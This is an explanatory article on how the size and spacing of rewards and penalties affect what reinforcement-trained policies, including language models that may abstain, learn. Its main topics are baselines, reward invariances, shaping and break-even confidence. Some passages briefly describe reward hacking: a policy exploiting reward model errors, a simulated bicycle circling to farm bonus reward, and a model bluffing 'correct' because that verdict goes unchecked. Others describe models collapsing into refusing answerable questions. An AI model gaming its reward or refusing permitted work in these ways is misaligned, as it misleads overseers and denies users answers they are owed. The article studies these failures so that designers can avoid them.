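# How the size and shape of rewards and penalties affect what a reinforcement-trained policy learns

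## How a reward number reaches a policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number for the result, and adjusts itself to earn higher numbers on average. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, walking robots and, on a large scale since the early 2020s, language models that have already learned from text. The number is the reward, and a reward below zero is a penalty. A designer chooses these numbers, such as +1 for a success and −1, −5 or 0 for a failure. The training algorithm does a good deal of arithmetic to turn them into changes in the program's behaviour, and that arithmetic may treat a +1 and a −1 quite differently.

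### A model that may decline to answer

When a language model that answers factual questions can reply "I don't know", each response is correct, wrong or an abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) gives these outcomes rewards of +1, −1 and 0, respectively. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the usual practice as +1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and proposes an adjustable penalty for wrong answers, with abstention at 0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and makes the reward for abstaining adjustable.

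The model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each response to each question. For one hard question, it might put 25% on the correct answer, 25% on abstaining and 50% on wrong answers. A real model spreads its probability over countless strings of words, but grouping them into three outcomes keeps the arithmetic simple. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the end of the response.

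In many tasks, rewards arrive at several points, and the policy is trained to maximise their sum, called the return. A robot that receives a reward of −1 for each of four steps and then 10 at the door has a return of 6. Discounting multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes three steps later counts as 7.29. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the standard setup for language models treats one prompt and one response as a whole episode, with a single reward at the end and usually no discounting, so the return equals the reward. Conversations and tasks with many turns can again involve several rewards that have to be summed.

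A value estimate is a prediction of the return from a given situation. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the expected reward for the hard question is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25.

### Five steps from an outcome to a probability

If training samples eight rollouts for this question and the outcomes match their probabilities exactly, two will be correct, two will be abstentions and four will be wrong. We will follow one of the wrong answers.

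1. A checker scores the outcome and returns −1.
2. The training code may transform the score. It might cap it, or subtract a charge for drifting away from the model that training started from (the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift). Here assume that the −1 passes through unchanged.
3. The code subtracts a baseline, in this case the average reward of the eight rollouts, −0.25. What remains is the advantage: −1 − (−0.25) = −0.75. Some methods also divide by the spread of the group, as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does, which would turn −0.75 into about −0.90.
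4. The advantage multiplies an update to the model's parameters.
5. The update moves the probabilities.

The fourth step is the policy gradient. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the sampled response, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$, $A$ for the advantage and $J$ for the expected reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

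The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled response more likely. A positive advantage moves them that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage determines how far. Lambert gives the core of this calculation in one line of code, `loss = -(seq_log_probs * advantages).mean()`.

The fifth step involves logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each option and then converts into probabilities that sum to one. If a rollout has advantage $A$ and the option it sampled has probability $\pi$, that option's logit moves by $A(1-\pi)$, and every other option's logit moves by $-A$ times its own probability. Averaging over the eight rollouts, with a step size of 1 (far larger than anyone would use), gives the following.

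| Outcome | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage | Average change in logit | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1 | +1.25 | +0.31 | 25% → 36% |
| Abstain | 2 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.06 | 25% → 28% |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.38 | 50% → 36% |

Abstaining earned a reward of 0 but still became more likely, because 0 was above the group's average of −0.25. The designer had made the reward and the penalty equal in size, at +1 and −1, but subtracting the average turned them into advantages of +1.25 and −0.75. With a stronger policy, the imbalance reverses. Six correct answers, one abstention and one wrong answer average 0.625, so each correct answer has an advantage of only +0.375, while the abstention has −0.625 and the wrong answer −1.625. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the penalties produce no update.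 *TruthRL* uses this dependence on the group average, and in groups that held only wrong answers and abstentions, the share of abstentions rose consistently over training.

It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the baseline biases training towards successes or failures. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero, and any constant that multiplies it drops out. Had the code above used no baseline, the abstaining rollouts would have contributed no update of their own, and yet the logit for abstention would still have risen by 0.06, since each penalised wrong answer releases some probability to it. The purpose of a baseline is to cut the noise in the estimate. (A group average that includes the rollout in question does shrink the expected update a little, by the same proportion for every outcome.)

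Other choices in these steps do change the average. The checker in the first step can change it by rejecting correct answers in an unusual format more often than it accepts wrong ones. Capping the reward at +0.5 in the second step halves the reward for success but leaves the penalty unchanged. Dividing by the spread in the third step gives some questions more weight than others. In the fourth step, the code may discard or shrink updates from advantages of one sign.

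In the last step, a reward makes a particular response more likely, while a penalty only makes one less likely and leaves the policy's existing probabilities to determine what replaces it. No setting removes this asymmetry. Suppose the policy starts again from the hard question and is updated on a single rollout with no baseline. A +1 on a correct answer raises its probability from 25% to 52% and makes everything else less likely. A −1 on a wrong answer lowers the probability of wrong answers from 50% to 32%, and the freed probability is split evenly between the correct answer and abstention because the policy already considered them equally likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for single tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text. A +1 raises the probability of the sampled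 token and lowers that of all the others, including ones that might have led to a correct answer by another path. A −1 lowers the probability of the sampled token and raises the rest in proportion to their current probabilities.

### Old rollouts, and how to measure what is left

The formula assumes on-policy training, in which the rollouts come from the current policy. Off-policy training uses rollouts from an older policy or a different one. The distinction is less clear in practice because sampling takes a lot of compute, so engineers commonly make one to four updates from each batch. Lambert describes most of these methods as derived for on-policy training but used slightly off-policy.

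The usual correction weights each rollout by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. After the update in the table, this ratio is 0.36/0.50, or 0.72, for wrong answers and 1.44 for correct answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, stops pushing a response further in the same direction once the ratio leaves a set band. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, both ratios are already outside it, so a second update from the same rollouts would not push either one further. Some later methods set the two edges at unequal distances from 1, which again makes rewards and penalties act differently.

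Entropy and pass@k describe aspects of a policy that its average score misses. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. The 25/25/50 policy has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and a policy that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A policy that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. A policy that is always right on one problem and always wrong on the other also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is still 50% because extra samples never solve the second problem. A reward scheme can therefore leave the average success rate unchanged while reducing the variety that makes repeated attempts useful.

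In practice, evaluators estimate pass@k from more than $k$ answers per problem. Zhu and colleagues compute $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ for each problem, where $n$ is the number of answers and $c$ is the number correct, and average over problems. The eight rollouts above, two of them correct, give a pass@4 estimate of 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

### What a negative number in a log may mean

The −1 in the example came from a program that checked the answer. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it suits mathematics, code and other work where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Where a program can't, developers train a second network, called a reward model, on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and use its score as the reward. This score is an approximation, and the policy may learn to exploit its errors, which is one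 form of reward hacking.

Checkers and learned reward models also differ in what a score of zero means. A checker's designer chooses which outcomes score zero. A reward model trained on comparisons is fitted only to the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. A response that scores −2 under such a model may be excellent if the alternatives scored −4.

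The baseline also causes confusion, because PPO and GRPO normalise rewards to an average of zero, as Zhu and colleagues note. A scheme that gives +1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else contains no penalty. But the average reward in the group of eight is 0.25, so every wrong answer and every abstention enters the update at −0.25. If a training log records this as a penalty, the term means only "below average". The KL penalty is separate and penalises drift in correct answers as much as in wrong ones. To interpret a negative number in a log, a reader needs to know at which of the five steps the code recorded it.

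### The best policy and the policy that training reaches

People who argue about reward values are often arguing about two different things. One is which policy would earn the most under the rewards. This is a question of arithmetic, and the training method has no part in it. If the model would answer correctly with probability $p$, attempting an answer under +1, 0 and −1 is worth $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, and abstaining is worth 0. The best policy, as *TIAR* (2026) sets out, abstains whenever $p$ is below 50%. Under the usual RLVR scheme, with no penalty for a wrong answer, an attempt is worth $p$, which is never less than zero, and so the best policy has no reason to abstain. (If training also subtracts a KL penalty, the best policy is the one that does best on the reward and the penalty together, and it may lie some way from either answer.)

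The policy that training reaches also depends on the policy it starts from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that rewarded several models for producing one exact line from a film, with a small penalty for rambling. The best policy for every model was to produce the line, but not every model learned it. Qwen2-7B produced the line 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of them, started at 0% and stayed there. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of the line first raised its rate to 43%, and the same reward then took it to 100%.

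In the earlier table, the average change in a logit is the outcome's share of the rollouts times its advantage. An outcome that never occurs has a share of zero, so raising the reward for the line from 1 to 100 would have no effect on a policy that never produces it. In a group of eight rollouts, a response with a probability of 3.5% appears at least once about a quarter of the time, and one with a probability of 0.5% appears about 4% of the time. In all the other groups, every rollout scores the same and the update is zero.

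Partial credit can help. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one competition mathematics problem, which it had solved in 4% of samples before training. It reached 10% with a reward for the final answer alone and 92% with credit for intermediate steps. However, they based that credit on the known solution to a single problem, and most designers will have less information than that. A version of the model whose correct answers they had deliberately suppressed stayed at 0% under both rewards. On the film line, credit for near misses raised Qwen3-1.7B to almost 50%. But among models that had already seen the line in training, the same credit produced fewer exact matches than the all-or-nothing reward. The researchers think this was probably because a close approximation already earned nearly as much as an exact match.

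## Working out which reward numbers change the best policy

A few lines of algebra are often enough to tell whether a change in the rewards will put a different policy on top.

The comparison between actions depends only on their average rewards. Course notes from Dublin City University compare an action that gives a reward of 1, 0 or −1, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with one that gives 3 or −3 with equal probability. The averages are 0.3 and 0, so the first action is better. If the second action's rewards change to 100 and −100, its average is still 0 and the ranking stays the same, even though half of all attempts now lose 100. A designer who can't accept that loss has to change one number without changing the other. For example, changing the penalty to −1000 and keeping the reward at 100 lowers the average to −450.

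### Multiplying or shifting every reward

Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $T$ for the number of steps. The return is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t .$$

Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the return $G$, and so every policy's expected return, by $c$. If $c$ is positive, the ranking of the policies stays the same. (A negative $c$ reverses it.) Rewards of 1 million, 0 and −1 million therefore have the same best policy as 1, 0 and −1.

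Adding a constant $k$ to the reward at every step adds $k(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})$ to the return of an episode with $T$ steps. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The same holds for episodes that never end, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1, because every policy then gains $k/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $k=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

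When a model gives one answer to one prompt, the episode has a single step, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer have the same best policy as 2, 1 and 0, or as 11, 10 and 9. Every reward in the last scheme is positive, but a wrong answer is just as bad a choice, because its reward is still 1 lower than for abstaining and 2 lower than for a correct answer.

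### Rewards with only two values

Suppose an agent receives a reward of $r$ on each step when a good event happens and a smaller reward $s$ when it doesn't. Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, proved that the best policy is the same for every such $r$ and $s$.

Take two actions, $a$ and $b$, in the same situation, in a task that never ends. After action $a$, the good event will happen on some of the later steps. Let $c$ be the expected number of those steps, each discounted for its delay, and let $d$ be the same count for the remaining steps. The value of $a$ is $cr+ds$. The value of $b$ is $er+fs$, where $e$ and $f$ are its own two counts. Every step is either good or not, so both pairs add up to the same total, $1/(1-\gamma)$. That makes $c-e$ equal to $f-d$, and the gap between the two values is

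$$(cr+ds)-(er+fs) = (c-e)(r-s).$$

The first factor depends only on how often the good event follows each action, and the second is always positive. So changing $r$ and $s$ can change the size of the gap but not its sign.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted steps total 10. Suppose action $a$ leads to 6 discounted good steps and action $b$ leads to 5. With rewards $(r, s) = (10, 9)$, the actions are worth 96 and 95. With (10, 0), they are worth 60 and 50, and with (1, −1), they are worth 2 and 0. Action $a$ is worth $r-s$ more than $b$ in each case, which is 1, 10 and 2 respectively.

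The proof holds the later behaviour fixed, but new rewards don't change the best way to continue either. A policy with $C$ discounted good steps out of a total of $N$ earns $sN+(r-s)C$, so the best policy is always the one with the largest $C$. The result also follows because scaling and shifting can turn any pair of rewards into any other pair in the same order. For example, (10, 5) becomes (5, 0) after subtracting 5, then (2, 0) after multiplying by 2/5, then (5, 3) after adding 3.

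This means that a larger penalty for wrong answers may not make a language model more careful. If the checker scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer, there are only two outcomes, so a penalty of 0, 1 or 5 gives the same best policy, which is to always guess. The penalty does change the size of the updates during training, unless the code rescales the rewards.

### Why spacing matters with three values

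When there are three different reward values, the choice of numbers can change the best policy. *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, an appendix to Humphrys's doctoral thesis, gives an example with two actions. One receives the middle reward on each of the first four steps, while the other receives none of those rewards but gets the top reward on the fifth. Both receive the same rewards after that.

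Let the lowest reward be 0, the middle one 1 and the top one $R$. Without discounting, the first action is worth 4 and the second is worth $R$. At $R=3$, the best policy takes the four small payments. At $R=5$, it waits for the large one. Nobody has changed the order of the rewards, only the distance between them. (With a discount factor of 0.9, the four payments are worth 3.44 and the late one 0.656$R$, so the switch comes at about 5.24.)

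By scaling and shifting three reward values, a designer can set any two of them freely, but this determines the third. If rewards of +1, 0 and −1 are changed so that the top one is 10 and the middle one is 4, the bottom one must become −2 to keep the best policy the same in every task. If the original rewards are +1, 0 and −5, the same changes require a bottom reward of −26. Scaling and shifting preserve the position of the middle reward between the other two, $(r_{\text{mid}}-r_{\text{low}})/(r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}})$, which is one half for the first scheme and five sixths for the second. For a model that can answer or abstain, this fraction is also the break-even confidence, the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining have the same expected reward.

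### Episodes that can end early

The result about adding a constant assumes that the policy can't affect how long an episode lasts. But in many tasks the policy can end the episode, for example by letting a robot fall over, losing a game, or stopping a program before it finishes.

A robot can either quit or walk to a goal. Quitting takes one step and gives a reward of −5. Walking takes 20 steps at −1 each, plus a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. Without discounting, the total reward is −5 for quitting and −20 + 10 = −10 for walking, so the best policy quits. Adding 1 to the reward at every step changes the totals to −4 for quitting and +10 for walking, so the best policy walks.

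The ranking changed because the constant was not added to a third outcome, the unstated reward of zero after the episode ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats a terminal state as one that the policy never leaves and that gives zero reward on every step from then on. On that view, the robot that quits receives −5 and then a string of zeros. The constant raised the reward on all 20 steps of the walk but on only one step of quitting. Adding it to the zeros as well would have preserved the ranking.

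| Change | Quit | Walk | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −10 | Quits |
| +0.5 on each step taken | −4.5 | 0 | Walks |
| +1 on each step taken | −4 | +10 | Walks |
| +1 on all 20 time steps, including those after quitting | +15 | +10 | Quits |

In this setting, the best policy depends on the size of the constant. Walking earns more than quitting once the constant exceeds 5/19, or about 0.26 per step. At +0.5, shorter routes still earn more, with 0 for a 20-step route and −2 for a 24-step route. At +1, the constant cancels the step penalty, so a 200-step route earns the same 10 as a 20-step route. Above +1, each extra step adds reward, so the best policy delays reaching the goal for as long as the task allows.

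The two-value theorem also fails when episodes can end early. Suppose one action leads to one good step before the episode ends, and another leads to three bad steps. If a good step earns 10 and a bad step earns 9, the actions earn 10 and 27, so the second is better. Under (10, 0) they earn 10 and 0, and under (1, −1) they earn 1 and −3, so the first is better in both cases.

The same problem arises with language models when the reward is given token by token. Even a small constant added to every token's reward can change the best policy, because the model determines when the response ends and a longer response accumulates more of the constant. A constant added once per response does not have this effect.

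### Adding rewards for progress without changing the best policy

When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a designer may add smaller ones along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can lead to unintended behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

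Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions where each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move makes a step forward worth +2 and a step back worth −1. Going forward and back then yields +1, so a policy that repeats this forever gets more total reward than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 for each backward move fixes this. A step back is then worth −4 and the round trip −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

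Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this repair into a general rule in 1999. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. For each move from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$, add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Over an episode, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

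The policy doesn't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that start by the same amount. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that single moves around a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards, but the loop as a whole can't become profitable if it wasn't before.

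Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from scaling and shifting, potential-based shaping is the only addition of this kind that is sure to preserve the best policies when the designer knows nothing about the task's rewards or how actions change its state.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping when the task never ends. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state gives $F=-9+10=1$ on every step.

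When episodes do end, the final potential has to be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move takes back the potential the previous move added, and after the last state there is no further move to do so. Suppose the robot's potential is minus the number of steps left to the goal, so that it starts at −20 and reaches 0 at the goal. Each step of the walk then earns −1 + 1 = 0, and the whole walk earns +10. Quitting earns −5 + 20 = +15 if its final state has a potential of zero. Shaping has added 20 to both options, so the best policy still quits. But if the code leaves the potential at −20 after the robot quits, quitting earns only −5 and the best policy walks.

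The designer may prefer that second result, but it still changes the task. It would be clearer to make the change openly, by raising the goal reward above 15 or the penalty for quitting above 10. Some researchers accept the change deliberately. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks with no reward except at a goal. With a final potential of zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. The paper's method does not set the final potentials to zero. This gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, in the hope of faster learning.

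Shaping can safely change how quickly training finds the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. A good potential is therefore a good first guess at the value of each state. In Klassen's example, each move on a grid has a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so a reasonable guess is the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Bahrpeyma notes that the equivalence applies to learners that store a separate value for each state and action, and that it may fail for neural networks.

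Potential-based shaping has no effect on language models trained on one total reward per response. If the potential is zero at the end, shaping adds the same amount to every response to a prompt, and subtracting the group average removes it. In the film-line experiment, Clay and colleagues gave credit for near misses, which had an effect because the credit remained at the end of the response. The guarantee for potential-based shaping therefore didn't cover it, and a designer who uses such credit has to check separately that the intended response still earns the most.

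### Which rewards are equivalent depends on their use

Two sets of rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Suppose policy A answers correctly 90% of the time and policy B 60%, both answer wrongly otherwise, and policy C always abstains. If a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the policies average 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If a wrong answer earns −5 instead, they average 0.4, −1.4 and 0. A is still best, but C now ranks above B. This order can matter in practice because training often stops short of the best policy.

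*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that two sets of rewards put all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 4 in one room and 0 in the other is equivalent to a reward of 2 in both.

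Requiring only that the best policies stay the same is a weaker condition, so more reward changes satisfy it. In Humphrys's undiscounted example, raising the top reward from 5 to 100 does not change the best policy, even though this is neither a scaling of all the rewards nor a form of shaping.

Fewer changes to the reward leave the policy unchanged when it has to keep some randomness. Skalse and colleagues (2022) study two kinds of random policy. One chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is the action's advantage over the best policy's average and $\beta$ sets how sharply the policy favours better actions. The other maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy. Shaping and redistribution leave both kinds unchanged, but scaling does not. In the earlier two-value example, the gap between actions $a$ and $b$ was 1 under (10, 9), 2 under (1, −1) and 10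 under (10, 0). With $\beta=1$ and only these two actions available, the first kind of policy chooses $a$ 73%, 88% and more than 99.99% of the time, respectively.

The same reasoning applies to training with a KL penalty. Doubling every reward while keeping the KL penalty fixed has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty. Changing rewards from (1, 0) to (1, −1) doubles the gap between them, so it also lets the best policy move further from the starting model.

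The 2022 paper also examines how much comparisons can reveal about the rewards behind them. It assumes unlimited comparisons between whole episodes by a judge who makes more mistakes when two returns are close. Because the error rate depends on the gap between the returns, the comparisons determine the scale of the rewards. They leave undetermined only the rewards for impossible moves and any potential-based shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state. If the judge never made mistakes, the comparisons would show only which episode was better, and the scale would remain unknown.

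| What has to stay the same | Positive scaling | Potential-based shaping | S′-redistribution | Other changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any that keep the same actions best |
| The order of all policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| A policy with an entropy bonus of fixed weight | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Comparisons by a judge who errs more on close calls | No | Only with equal potentials at every start | No | Rewards for moves that can't happen |

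Comparisons between responses don't determine what constant is added to a reward model's scores. If people only compared responses to the same prompt, that constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the language model handled the first prompt better.

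## Setting the size of a penalty against the size of a reward

The break-even confidence, or the bar for short, depends on how large the penalty is relative to the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns $R$, a wrong answer costs $P$ and an abstention earns 0. If the model would be right with probability $p$, an attempt is worth $pR-(1-p)P$ on average. That is more than zero when

$$p > \frac{P}{P+R}.$$

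The fraction on the right is the bar, which is 50% when the reward and penalty are equal. To set the bar at $t$, the designer sets $P = R\,t/(1-t)$, so a bar of 75% needs a penalty three times the reward, 90% needs nine times, and 99% needs 99 times. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it, and papers on language models often call it Chow's rule.

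If abstaining earns $a$ instead of 0, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{P+a}{P+R}.$$

If a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, an abstention reward of +0.5 raises the confidence threshold for answering to 75%, and −0.5 lowers it to 25%. At −1, abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, and the threshold falls to zero. A designer who wants a 90% threshold can set the rewards for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers to +1, 0 and −9, or to +1, +0.8 and −1. The best policy is the same under both schemes because one is a scaled and shifted copy of the other, but the gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 10 in the first and 2 in the second. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning and uses a fixed positive reward to control how often it does so. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the threshold equals the abstention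 reward, so a reward of 0.7 sets a 70% threshold.

Tests can use the same arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted marks for wrong answers. Nine of the ten language model benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", which encourages guessing.

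### What happened to models trained this way

*TruthRL* reports the most useful figures, because it varies only the reward for abstaining and keeps the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to answer factual questions with access to retrieved documents. Before training, it answered 48.8% correctly and 43.5% wrongly.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
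|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the bar from 25% to 50% cut wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and correct answers by only 1.1, so about 13% of the answers given up were correct. Raising it from 50% to 75% cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1, so about 63% of those given up were correct. The rule predicts between 25% and 50% for the first change and between 50% and 75% for the second. The direction is right, but the agreement can only be rough because these are differences between separately trained models.

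*TruthRL* concludes that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. That conclusion depends on its measure of success, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which gives each outcome the same weight as the reward scheme that scores abstentions 0. If the measure instead gave each abstention half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score 51.6, and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2. A designer has to decide what an abstention is worth to the model's users before asking which reward works best.

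Abstention training can also reduce the share of correct answers. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 22.7% correct and 61.4% wrong over four sets of questions before training, and 18.6% correct and 12.9% wrong after it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* likewise finds that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Both measures improved in one example from *Honesty over Accuracy*, a logic puzzle chosen to illustrate the method rather than to show an average result. A model trained without a penalty was wrong 93.8% of the time on that puzzle. With a penalty of 1, it was wrong 9.4% of the time and right 42.2% of the time.

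If the training data label which questions have an answer, the designer can also reward abstention differently on answerable and unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards abstaining on unanswerable questions and tests penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for abstaining on answerable ones. With no penalty, accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply and false refusals rose. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5.

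In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested whether the break-even rule predicts where training ends. One of their models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right on 70.1% of the grade-school mathematics problems it attempted. For a problem of average difficulty, attempting and abstaining are therefore worth the same at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 2.9, but in two runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of problems. The turning point was somewhat higher than predicted. The researchers' explanation is that a model can improve during training, and once it is right 75% of the time, it breaks even at a penalty of 3.

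In another case, the safe option is a bluff. A model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "correct", it receives a sure reward $b$, because nothing checks that verdict. If it answers "buggy", it receives $r$ only if it also supplies an input on which the function fails. On a buggy function, looking for the bug is worth more than bluffing when $pr$ exceeds $b$, where $p$ is the chance of finding such an input. Across seven combinations of model and task, including the mathematics problems, no run that began above this break-even point ended in collapse, although some that began just above it first moved towards bluffing.

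A much larger reward made the two code models worse at recognising correct programs. With $pr$ at twice $b$, they still recognised 79% and 78% of them, compared with 80% and 74% before training. With $pr$ at three times $b$, they recognised only 45% and 52%, and labelled most of the rest buggy. The higher reward had made the models more likely to answer "buggy" in general, including on programs with no bug.

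### How a heavy penalty can teach inaction

With a penalty of 9, the best policy is still to answer the questions that the model gets right more than 90% of the time, rather than to refuse everything. But training on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others.

Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 95% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With a penalty of 9, attempting an easy question has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and attempting a hard one has an expected reward of 0.2 − 7.2 = −7. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.25. But a model that starts by answering everything averages −3.25. If each update changes its general tendency to answer, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, and it stops answering both. Its average reward rises from −3.25 to 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

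*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. Across 500 questions that the model could answer well, the median probability that it would answer fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten updates, in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward updates from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

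Recovery is slow because the update to the choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to the product of their probabilities. This product is 0.25 when the two are equally likely and about 0.001 when the model answers one question in a thousand. The KL penalty's effect on the choice shrinks by the same factor, so it does little to get the model answering again. In a single run, a 7B model took about 6,000 updates to start answering again after the collapse.

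Che and colleagues built their training mix so that answering everything would lose points on average, and they argue that the collapse depends on this. Designers can check for it by scoring the starting model under the proposed rewards. The Llama model in *TruthRL* began with slightly more correct answers than wrong ones, so with a penalty of 1 its average was just above zero. With a penalty of 9, it would have been −3.4. (The training code may also change what a large penalty does. When a group contains only one attempt, dividing by the group's spread gives a penalty of 9 the same effect as a penalty of 1.)

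Inaction can take forms other than "I don't know". In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. A typical reward was between 0.1 and 0.8. Copying the prompt, repeating phrases and several other faults each carried a penalty of 0.1 to 0.3, and one post could incur several penalties. The model fell back on bland, familiar text, and at one stage it repeated its own instructions. The researchers concluded that the penalties had overwhelmed the rewards, and reduced the penalties by 60% to 75%.

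The break-even formula shows why that could happen. Suppose an original post receives a reward of 0.5 if it avoids every fault and −0.85 if it doesn't, while a bland post receives 0.1. The original post then has the higher expected reward only if it avoids every fault more than 70% of the time. Reducing the penalty to 0.25 lowers that threshold to 47%.

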